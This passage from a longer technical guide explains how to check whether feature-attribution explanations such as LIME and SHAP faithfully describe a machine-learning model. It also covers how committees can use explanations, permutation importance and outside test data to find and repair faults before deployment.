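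The number of queries needed to find a counterfactual depends on how many features have to change. For the loan applicant, three queries cover every change to one feature. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. Wachter and colleagues avoided this search with an optimiser that follows the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. An outsider who can only submit inputs must estimate the gradients or search another way. Showing that no counterfactual exists takes more queries than finding one. Cheon and colleagues sampled 500 changes to one feature and required all of them to fail before concluding, with 99% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the feasible changes to that feature would lead to approval.

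## How to check that an explanation describes the model

An explanation can look sensible and still misdescribe the model. It depends on a limited number of queries and a few settings, neither of which appears in the final list of features. Anyone who can query the model can test the explanation, and this section starts with the tests that take the least effort. These tests check only whether the explanation matches the model. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, point out that faithfulness and robustness are only weakly tied to the purposes explanations serve, so an explanation may pass every test without improving anyone's decisions.

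### Measure the fit, then repeat the run

LIME fits a surrogate to the model's outputs, so a user should start by measuring how well the two match on fresh perturbations. A common measure is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the lender's model in the previous section, the equally weighted fit has an R² of 0.89. A value near zero means the surrogate's straight line fits the model poorly, so its weights describe very little of the model's behavior.

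A high value applies only to the neighbourhood that the kernel defines. In the loan example, the explanation with the very narrow kernel fitted perfectly near the applicant but gave an impossible negative risk farther away. A good fit therefore means little unless the kernel width is also reported. Fidelity alone is also too weak a standard. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that an "explanation" that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but tells the user nothing new.

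The next check is to run the method again with new random samples. If the top feature changes or a weight switches sign, the sample was too small. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues raised the number of perturbations until LIME's weights stopped changing noticeably. They settled on 3,000 for two tabular datasets and 500 for news texts.

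Narrow kernels need more samples because they give most perturbations almost no weight. *GLIME* (2023) derives a sample size that is guaranteed to be enough. This size grows with e^(4/σ²), where σ is the kernel width, so halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. The guarantee is very conservative. For 20 features it includes a factor of 2^80, whereas Krishna and colleagues needed only 3,000 perturbations for a dataset with that many features.

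A user can avoid sampling error in Shapley values by querying every combination of features, if there are few enough. Krishna and colleagues did this for one dataset with seven features, querying all 128 combinations. When there are too many features for that, *Verified SHAP* (2026) provides proven bounds on the exact values for neural networks.

Repetition reveals only random error. A badly chosen setting produces the same wrong explanation every time.

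### Change the settings

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested LIME on a model simple enough to read:

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

The inputs had ten features, eight of which had no effect on the model's output. With a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4, x₂ about −4.1 and the others roughly zero. It found the right features and signs, but it made x₁ look almost three times as important as x₂, when the model responds equally strongly to both. With a width of 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation.

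LIME can give a numerical feature zero weight even when the model uses it. By default, LIME divides each feature's range into four bins, and the surrogate's only input for that feature is whether a copy falls into the same bin as the original. The feature's weight therefore reflects the difference between the model's average output inside the bin and its average output outside. Suppose a score rises steadily with income, and the applicant is in the bin from £30,000 to £40,000. Some copies outside the bin have lower incomes and some have higher ones. At certain kernel widths, their weighted average income equals the average inside the bin, so income gets a weight of zero although it affects everybody's score.

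*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME recovers the coefficients of a linear model if it has enough samples and doesn't group feature values into bins. Users can turn binning off, but they then lose explanations such as "income between £30,000 and £40,000 counted against you".

Garreau and von Luxburg simplified LIME's sampling and weighting in their earlier analysis, then studied the default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). For a linear model, the explanation's weights are again proportional to the coefficients, and features that the model ignores get zero apart from sampling noise. Weights can still cancel out at certain kernel widths. The default version also gives the same explanation to any two people whose values fall into the same bins, while a tiny change that moves a value across a bin boundary can produce a completely different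 one. For models built from decision trees, the bins can produce misleading artefacts.

A user should recompute a LIME explanation at several kernel widths and for slightly altered inputs. For Shapley values, the user should vary the background data that fill in absent features. In the loan example, changing how absent features were filled in moved the largest contribution from the late payment to the high debt. If a conclusion holds under only one setting, the user should report that setting with it or drop the conclusion.

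### Look for inputs that could not occur

Tabular LIME samples each feature separately, so features that are highly correlated in the real data are uncorrelated in the perturbations. Kernel SHAP has the same problem when it replaces the features it leaves out with other people's values and ignores correlations.

In the lender example, every applicant in postcode C had a late payment on record, so a perturbed copy with postcode C and no late payment matches no real applicant. The training data contained no such applicants and the test score does not cover them, but the model's scores for these copies still enter the explanation. A user can check for this problem by comparing the perturbations with the nearest real records. If many have no close match, the explanation depends heavily on the model's output for cases it will never be given.

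Filling the gaps only with values from people who share the known features avoids most impossible inputs, but it assigns importance to the postcode, which the model never uses. The user has to decide whether the explanation should describe the model alone, including its behaviour on unrealistic inputs, or the model together with the correlations in the data.

Correlated features cause another problem when a lender retrains its model. Suppose the old and new models are equally accurate, but one relies on the late payment and the other on the postcode. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are correlated in this way. Its remedy is to average over many models. This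 makes the ranking more stable, but a loan officer who wants to know why a particular model refused an applicant needs the ranking for that model.

### Compare methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers could not be compared between methods. They considered explanations to disagree when they differed in the most important features, the order of those features, or the direction of their effects. One data scientist described two explanations of a loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and another in which the bankruptcy counted against it.

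The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

FeatureAgreement = |top_k(E₁) ∩ top_k(E₂)| / k

Feature agreement is the fraction of features that two explanations' lists have in common. Stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. Two other measures compare how the explanations order a set of features that the user selects. Feature agreement can overstate how similar two explanations are when the model has few features. With seven features, any two lists of five must share at least three, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists average 0.71.

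The team then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use a model's gradients. One test used a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom the COMPAS software had rated as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a model that sorted news by topic, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the image patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. This agreement is weak evidence that both are right, because they hide the same patches and could share the same error.

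In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the defendant model and said which explanation they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and in another third, participants said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring a property such as fidelity.

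Choosing explanations by intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to find a model's faults, because if the model relies on something absurd, an accurate explanation will look wrong.

Another response is to change the model by making agreement between explanation methods part of its training objective, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. Developers can then control how much the methods disagree, but agreement they have trained for is weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate. The paper treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other checks.

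Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong, because they are used to answer different questions, as in the earlier example of the sickness score. The user can settle such a disagreement by deciding which question matters and testing the model to answer it. If two explanations differ on whether a bankruptcy helped or hurt, the user can remove the bankruptcy from the record and see whether the score rises or falls.

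### Delete the features that are said to matter

As a general test of an explanation, the user can remove the features with the largest weights, query the model again, and compare the change in the prediction with the change from removing the same number of randomly chosen features. If removing the highest-weighted features changes the prediction no more than removing random ones, the explanation has failed the test.

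Removing one feature at a time can make a reasonable explanation look wrong. For example, a lender's model might give a default risk of 0.70 to anyone with a late payment or high debt, and 0.10 to everyone else. For an applicant with both, removing either one leaves the score at 0.70, but removing both lowers it to 0.10. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.30, which is reasonable, but neither would seem to matter in the one-at-a-time test. Ribeiro and colleagues saw this effect in 2016, when a method that removed features one by one did poorly on decision trees. It is therefore better to remove features in groups as well as singly.

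Deleting features can also create unrealistic inputs. The Remove and Retrain procedure avoids this by training the model again without those features. But retraining requires access to the model, which, as Krishna and colleagues note, people often lack when they need explanations. The retrained model is also a different model, which may have learned to get the same information from other features.

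Anchors and counterfactuals are easier to test because they imply definite predictions about the model's output. The user can test an anchor by measuring its precision again on fresh perturbations, and a counterfactual by submitting the altered input, which takes a single query.

### Test the method on a model whose workings are known

For most black-box models, nobody knows the correct explanation, so Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two kinds of model that people can read, logistic regression and decision trees. They trained these models to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, limiting each to at most ten words per review. LIME listed ten words per review, and the researchers measured recall, the share of the words the model used that appeared in LIME's list. Average recall over the 400 test reviews in each dataset was above 90% for both kinds of model.

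This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words when a model uses only a few. It does not cover the models for which people most need explanations, such as large neural networks. Recall also ignores whether the weights have the right size or sign, and it does not penalise irrelevant words. If a model used only four words for a review, a list with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. The models used only the presence or absence of words, so the test did not involve the bins that cause problems with numerical data.

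Later theory suggests that the models in the test were favourable cases. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME gives meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees, the kinds of model used in the test. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) reaches a similar result for linear models and simple shape detectors. Neither result extends to complex models in general.

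A failure on a simple model is more informative than a success, because if a method misdescribes a model with two features, users have little reason to trust it on a model with a million. For a more demanding test, users can build a model that follows known rules and resembles their own in size and type of data, as researchers do when they plant a spurious correlation in a model.

### What a feature attribution cannot establish

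Some errors remain even when the attribution is exact. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can conclude from an attribution about how the model would respond to a change in one feature. In a small example of the difficulty, three models score loan applicants from income alone. A higher score is better, and the five incomes in the table are equally common in the background data.

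| Income | Rising model | Flat model | Falling model |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| £30,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| £40,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £50,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| £60,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When a model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score. For someone earning £40,000, that is 0.20 in all three models. Earning £10,000 more would raise the score in one model, leave it unchanged in another and lower it in the third, and you can't tell which from the Shapley value. The Shapley value can also change when the scores near the applicant's income do not. If the model whose score rises gave 0.80 instead of 0.10 to the lowest and highest incomes, the Shapley value would fall to −0.08, even though the model's scores between £30,000 and £50,000 would be the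 same.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this. It applies under four conditions:

- The attribution method is *complete*, which is another name for the efficiency axiom, here with the average prediction as the starting point. It is also *linear*, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties.
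- The feature can vary continuously around the input in question.
- The background data include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The model comes from a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognising the first kind, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then, whatever rule the user applies,

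specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, so two common inferences are not guaranteed to be correct. An applicant seeking a better decision cannot assume that increasing a feature with a positive attribution would increase the output. Nor can a developer checking for a suspected spurious correlation conclude from an attribution of zero that the model is insensitive to the feature.

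The theorem does not cover LIME, which is not complete, or linear models, for which SHAP gives the right answer. It also does not cover features with only two values, like those in the original loan example. It concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still be right for most models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this by proving that, for a family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between 25% and 50% of the time.

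They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and checked the attributions against how the output changed when they moved a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test, both on the direction of the effect and on whether the effect was sizeable. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

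The Shapley values used in SHAP divide up the difference between a prediction and an average. They were never meant to predict the effect of a change, but people use them that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival results.

Their own remedy is to query the model directly. Suppose a model's output can change at most L times as fast as the feature. To find out whether it changes by at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ, the user tries n random values in that range. The probability of detecting an effect is at least

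1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for 92%. The cost rises steeply when several features change together, and for ten features it takes about 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. The responsiveness scores that Cheon and colleagues proposed for loan applicants also rely on direct queries.

### State where the explanation holds

Günther and colleagues extended the criticism to anchors and counterfactuals. They call an explanation informative if the set of models consistent with it is less complex than the set consistent with the prediction alone. By this standard, counterfactuals are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP values and anchors are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. Counterfactuals become informative if the user also knows that the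 model's output cannot change abruptly, and SHAP values and anchors do if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

"Uninformative" is a technical term here. The counterfactual "you would get the loan with a balance of $14,000" is true, and it may be useful to an applicant who reaches exactly $14,000 with everything else unchanged. But applicants also expect $15,000 to be enough and the offer to hold when they are two years older, and the counterfactual doesn't guarantee either.

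*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever supplies an explanation should state how far it applies. In the paper's example, a decision tree trained on German credit data rejects an applicant who has no savings. The explanation card advises the applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that any larger amount would also work, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision.

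They also apply the idea to SHAP, with a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the SHAP values of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the values rose with age. But when they changed only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The plot leaves out how the SHAP values of other features change with age. The card therefore shows the largest and smallest change in the prediction that varying age produces for any patient in the group. If the two are far apart, the doctor knows not to read the plot as the effect of age.

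Some explanations are still not useful after this repair. For a very irregular model, the card may show that a counterfactual holds only for tiny changes, or that a SHAP plot cannot be interpreted. The applicant or doctor at least learns this before acting on the explanation.

### Use a model that needs no separate explanation

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues had already written that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. Rudin considered such errors unacceptable in decisions about matters such as bail or medical treatment. She recommended models that people can read directly, such as short lists of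 rules, small decision trees or scores that add up a few features. The calculation in such a model is also its explanation, so nobody has to check whether the two match. When the explanation is separate, suppliers can also make it look harmless even though the model is not.

The main objection to using a readable model is that complex models are often more accurate. Rudin disputed this for tables of meaningful features, and Krishna and colleagues' test results fit her view. On the defendant data, logistic regression and a neural network both reached 84% accuracy. On data about 1,000 German loan applicants, logistic regression reached 74%, the neural network 70% and a random forest 75%. These are only two small datasets, but they come from the kinds of decision she had in mind. The objection is much stronger for photographs and free text, where a readable model would have to work with individual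 pixels or words.

A model can be too complex to read as a whole and still behave simply around a particular case. The explanation cards rely on this. They can show that the effects of separate features are nearly additive for one patient and similar patients. Günther and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that useful explanations for every case are possible only if the model is already simple. If so, a black box can have reliable explanations for some people but not others, and a hospital or court would have to decide how to handle those without one.

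A model can be easy to read and still be bad. If patient ID numbers reveal the diagnosis, a short list of rules will use them too, although a developer is more likely to notice. Readability may not help the model's users either. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

A bank or hospital can still easily try Rudin's proposal before buying a black box for a decision based on tabular data. It can have a readable model trained on the same data and compare the two models on the same test cases. If the readable model is about as accurate, the buyer loses little accuracy by choosing it and no longer has to check whether an explanation matches the model.

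## How to use explanations to inspect a model before it is put to use

A committee that has to approve a model can use explanations to look for faults that the test score doesn't reveal. It chooses a set of predictions, has them explained, and asks people who know the subject whether the reasons make sense. It can also compare candidate models this way. If a model relies on something it shouldn't, the developers remove the feature or correct the data, retrain the model and inspect it again. Finally, they test the retrained model on data from another source. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes the repair as a loop of explanation, human feedback and update, and reviews 15 studies that applied it to language-processing models.

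### Choose which predictions to read

Nobody can read thousands of explanations, so the committee has to choose which ones to read. It needs to include correct predictions as well as mistakes, because a leak or a spurious correlation often makes predictions correct for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup messages without noticing the serious problems in the data.

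Submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, selects a few explanations that between them mention as many important features as possible. The reader sets a budget B, the number of explanations they are willing to read. The method runs LIME on all n cases and collects the results in a matrix W, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry W_ij is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of case i, ignoring its sign. Each feature then gets a global importance:

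I_j = √( Σ_i W_ij )

The square root keeps common features from dominating. If all weights are equal, a word that appears in 100 explanations is ten times as important as a word that appears in one. The coverage of a set V of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σ_j I_j · 1[ W_ij > 0 for some case i in V ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the set of at most B cases with the highest coverage.

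Suppose a clinic has explanations for five of a flu model's predictions, and every feature that appears in an explanation has a weight of 1.

| | Patient ID | Fever | Cough | Headache | Monday visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance I_j | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |

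With a budget of two, the method starts with patient 2, whose explanation covers fever and cough for a total of 3.41. Patient 3 would do equally well. After patient 2, patients 3 and 4 would add nothing, patient 1 would add 1 for the ID, and patient 5 would add 2 for the headache and the Monday visit. So the method picks patient 5 and reaches a coverage of 5.41 out of a possible 6.41. The committee learns that the model uses the day of the visit, but not that it also uses the patient ID.

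Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The method therefore builds the set greedily, at each step adding the explanation that raises coverage the most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that an explanation adds no more coverage to a set than to any smaller set within it, because the larger set may already cover some of that explanation's features. For functions like this, a greedy search always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives the more exact bound 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k for k explanations, which is 75% for two and about 67% for six.

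The guarantee applies to the importance of the features covered, not to the share of faults found. A feature that affects few predictions has low importance, so a small budget may leave it out even if the model should not be using it.

The method is also slow because it needs a LIME explanation for every case before it can pick any, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. At the speeds Ribeiro and colleagues measured in 2016, explaining 1,000 predictions would take up to 50 minutes for their random forest and about a week for their image network. The method is also hard to apply to photographs, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another and therefore no column in the matrix. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing properties such as colour instead, but left this to future work.

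A selection that mentions many features may still be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) cites an earlier argument that submodular pick is limited as a way to predict a model's global behaviour. Seppäläinen and colleagues therefore choose explanations by how well they predict the black box's output. Their method treats each local explanation as a small model and tests it on every case. A case is covered if at least one chosen explanation comes within a set tolerance of the black box's output. For many problems, five explanations were enough to imitate the black box faithfully. The committee can also see what share of cases no chosen explanation fits.

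### Summarise the model over all cases

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is a cheaper way to find the features a model depends on. The inspector shuffles one feature's values among the cases, queries the model again and records how much its errors increase:

VI_j = Σ_i [ L(y_i, f(x_i with feature j shuffled)) − L(y_i, f(x_i)) ]

Here y_i is the correct answer for case i and L is the loss, a measure of error. The model that predicts flu for anyone seen on a Monday is right about 930 of 1,000 patients. If half of the patients have flu, shuffling the day of the visit reduces the number of correct predictions to about 500, while shuffling any symptom changes nothing. With just one number per feature, the committee can see that the model relies on the day of the visit and ignores symptoms.

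Permutation importance doesn't show the direction of an effect. Partial dependence does, by setting the feature to the same value v for everyone and averaging the model's outputs:

PD_j(v) = (1/N) Σ_i f(x_i with feature j set to v)

In the lender's model, where half of the applicants have high debt, the average score is 0.15 if nobody has a late payment and 0.50 if everybody does. These averages don't show that a late payment raises the score more for applicants with high debt. An individual conditional expectation plot shows this difference by drawing a separate line for each applicant.

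Both summaries can mislead when features are correlated, because they use the model's predictions for cases that cannot occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy among the patients creates records of pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them count as much as its predictions for pregnant women.

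The loan data had a similar gap, since the late payment and postcode C always occurred together. Suppose a second model gives all real applicants the same scores as the first, but gives 0.90 to anyone whose payment record and postcode don't fit this pattern. Its partial dependence on the late payment rises from 0.525 to 0.70, half the increase of the first model. It also appears to depend on the postcode, which has no effect in the first model. The explanations differ even though the two models would make the same decision about every applicant the lender has seen.

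Hooker and Mentch tested how often this matters using data from a known formula, a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked them above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The linear model still gave the right order. Permutation importance fails when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, because the output of such a model in regions without data depends on how it extrapolates.

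A regression model can extrapolate badly too if it includes interactions between features. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted such a model to house prices in Boston. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the share of land zoned for large plots first, with a value of about 220. When they allowed only realistic changes, its value fell to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the most important features. SHAP had the same weakness. It gave property tax a value of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6.0, because its calculation included predictions as low as −1,000. Extrapolation had little effect on a random forest trained on the same data, although forests did badly in Hooker and Mentch's simulation. An inspector therefore can't tell from the type of model alone whether the ranking is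 reliable.

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only in ways that fit the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues convert the features to a normal distribution, predict each from the rest, shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, and convert back. They prove that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula, a model of how features depend on one another, describes the data. Another remedy is to remove or shuffle the feature and train a new model. When Hooker and Mentch did this for a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature went from being one of the more important features to one of the less important.

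These remedies also change the measure's meaning to what a feature adds to the others, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes of conditional shuffling. In the loan data, the late payment and the postcode carry the same information, so a model retrained without one of them predicts just as well, and both get an importance of zero. Someone investigating discrimination by neighbourhood would then wrongly dismiss the postcode. Hooker and Mentch recommend also removing correlated features in pairs and retraining, which would show how much the two matter together.

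Accumulated local effects are the usual alternative to partial dependence. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) illustrates the difference with height and weight. To find the average output at a height of 1.80 m, partial dependence gives everyone that height, including people who weigh 10 kg. Accumulated local effects divide height into short intervals and change it only for the people already in each interval:

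ALE(v) = Σ_k average over people in interval k of [ f(upper end, rest) − f(lower end, rest) ]

The sum runs over the intervals up to height v, and "rest" stands for each person's other features. Each altered set of features is close to a real person's, so the model hardly has to extrapolate. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends this method for correlated features and partial dependence for independent ones.

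### Read the explanations against domain knowledge

A summary can show that a model uses the day of the visit to diagnose flu, but someone has to recognise that this is a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could do this with a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

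Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

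| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group. Bierer, Beck Dallaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, explain that testing one group before and after an intervention can show that something changed but not that the intervention caused it. In a short session, the most likely alternative cause is repetition. The students saw the two mistakes a second time, and being asked about trust again may have made them suspect that something was wrong. A control group could have seen the photographs twice without explanations to measure this effect.

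Repetition probably doesn't account for most of the rise from 12 to 25, because the explanations highlighted the snow. The fall in trust is harder to interpret. Seventeen students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation, and the result would have looked the same if explanations simply made people more suspicious of any model. Testing whether the distrust was warranted would have required showing students explanations of a good classifier as well.

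### Compare candidate models

Comparing two models avoids this problem, because general suspicion doesn't help anyone choose between them. Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated the choice. They added ten artificial features to reviews of books and DVDs. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it looked informative. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both and was useless. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, too close to show which was better, but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5 points.

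A simulated user read a set of explanations for each forest and marked every artificial feature in them. The user then counted the predictions that would change without the marked features, and chose the forest with fewer such predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME explanations than with explanations from a method that removed features one at a time. Submodular pick improved the results further, especially when the user read only a few explanations. The simulated user recognised every artificial feature on sight, so the results don't measure how well a person would use the explanations.

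The human version used the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier. The original scored 94.0% on its own test set and 57.3% on web pages, and the cleaned version scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Crowd workers, who needed only basic knowledge of religion, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with up to six words per explanation, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The four settings, with 100 workers each, combined one of two explanation methods with either random selection or submodular pick.

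Most workers chose the better classifier in every setting, even though the other one had higher test scores. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* reports that 75% did so with LIME and randomly selected messages, and submodular pick raised the share considerably. But every worker saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen correctly from the messages and predictions alone.

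*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) included a group that saw no explanations. The study's 43 participants, who had some experience with machine learning, compared two image classifiers. One detected buses and trains, and the other was supposed to, but its training data had cars, vans and trucks labelled as buses and trains. After seeing 32 examples, participants mostly had to say which classifier was more likely to be right about a new image. The group without explanations was right 68% of the time. Six other groups saw highlighted images and averaged between 49% and 80%, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

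Even an artificial "oracle" explanation, designed to reveal the right choice, did not significantly improve participants' choices between classifiers. Participants who saw it did describe the classifiers better, with 42% mentioning that one classifier mistook other vehicles for buses or trains, compared with 17% of those who saw no explanations. With only about six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The two real explanation methods also used the networks' internals, so the experiment did not test LIME. It does show that people can understand a model's fault better without choosing better between models.

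### Remove the fault and retrain

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked crowd workers to repair the original newsgroup classifier. Each of ten workers saw ten explanations with ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted each worker's marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier on what remained. Five new workers then inspected each of these ten classifiers, and their deletions produced 50 more. A third round produced 250. Workers took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, so the three rounds behind each final classifier took just under 11 minutes of work.

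Average accuracy on the web pages rose with each round, although the workers did not know those pages existed. Submodular pick again led to better results than random selection. Workers who used it removed an average of 200 words per path, compared with 157 for random selection. At least half of the workers removed 174 of the 200 words, and all of them removed 68, so the improvement did not depend on a few unusually perceptive workers.

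Repeating the loop matters because a retrained model can replace a deleted feature with another that carries the same information. When the developers delete the message headers, the newsgroup classifier uses the names of frequent posters instead. Workers may notice such a replacement in the new explanations if they can recognise the feature, which they could not do with the unexplained image features in the breast cancer competition.

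Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that repairs which improve individual predictions can add up to a worse model overall. People tend to correct the few features that differ most from their expectations and ignore the rest, and they are poor at adjusting numerical weights. Developers should therefore compare the model's results before and after each round of repairs, and keep the old version in case they need to undo a change.

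The newsgroup data also made the repair unusually easy. A lay person can see that a word such as "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, and the researchers knew about the problem before they recruited anyone. Five of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni reviewed used the same collection of messages. Their survey cites a criticism that faults in this kind of research are often obvious enough to remove with simple text cleaning, such as deleting punctuation and names. In such cases, a developer could fix the model without explanations.

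Subtler faults are harder to repair. One tool in the survey worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on differences between reviews of different kinds of product. Feedback also improved models only slightly when they were already reasonably good. In the newsgroup and husky experiments, participants could recognise the fault from a single word or a patch of background. There would be no such clue in a loan model that gives too much weight to income or combines two sensible features badly. The 2016 experiments show that people can find and remove conspicuous faults that researchers already know about, but finding faults that nobody suspects requires different tests.

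### Test on data from another source

Developers have to judge the repair on data collected separately from the original test set. The cleaned newsgroup classifier did worse than the uncleaned one on that test set, and Ribeiro and colleagues could see the improvement because they had also collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects from outside directories. A hospital could use records from another hospital, and a lender could use applications from a later year or another region.

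If such data already exist, the committee can use them to compare the candidates. The web pages would have been enough to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers without any explanations. Explanations are most useful when there are no outside data yet, or when the model does badly on outside data and the developers need to know why. They can also suggest what data to collect. If the explanations highlight snow, the developers should look for photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass.

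Developers should not use the outside data to repair the model. If they repeatedly change the model to raise its score on the same web pages, they may fit it to the peculiarities of those pages, and will need a third source of data for an unbiased test.

The better of two models may still be too inaccurate to use. The cleaned classifier labeled 69.0% of the web pages correctly, on a task where guessing would be right half the time. The workers who preferred it chose the better model, but a committee could reasonably have rejected both.

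## Whether explanations reveal faults that nobody suspected

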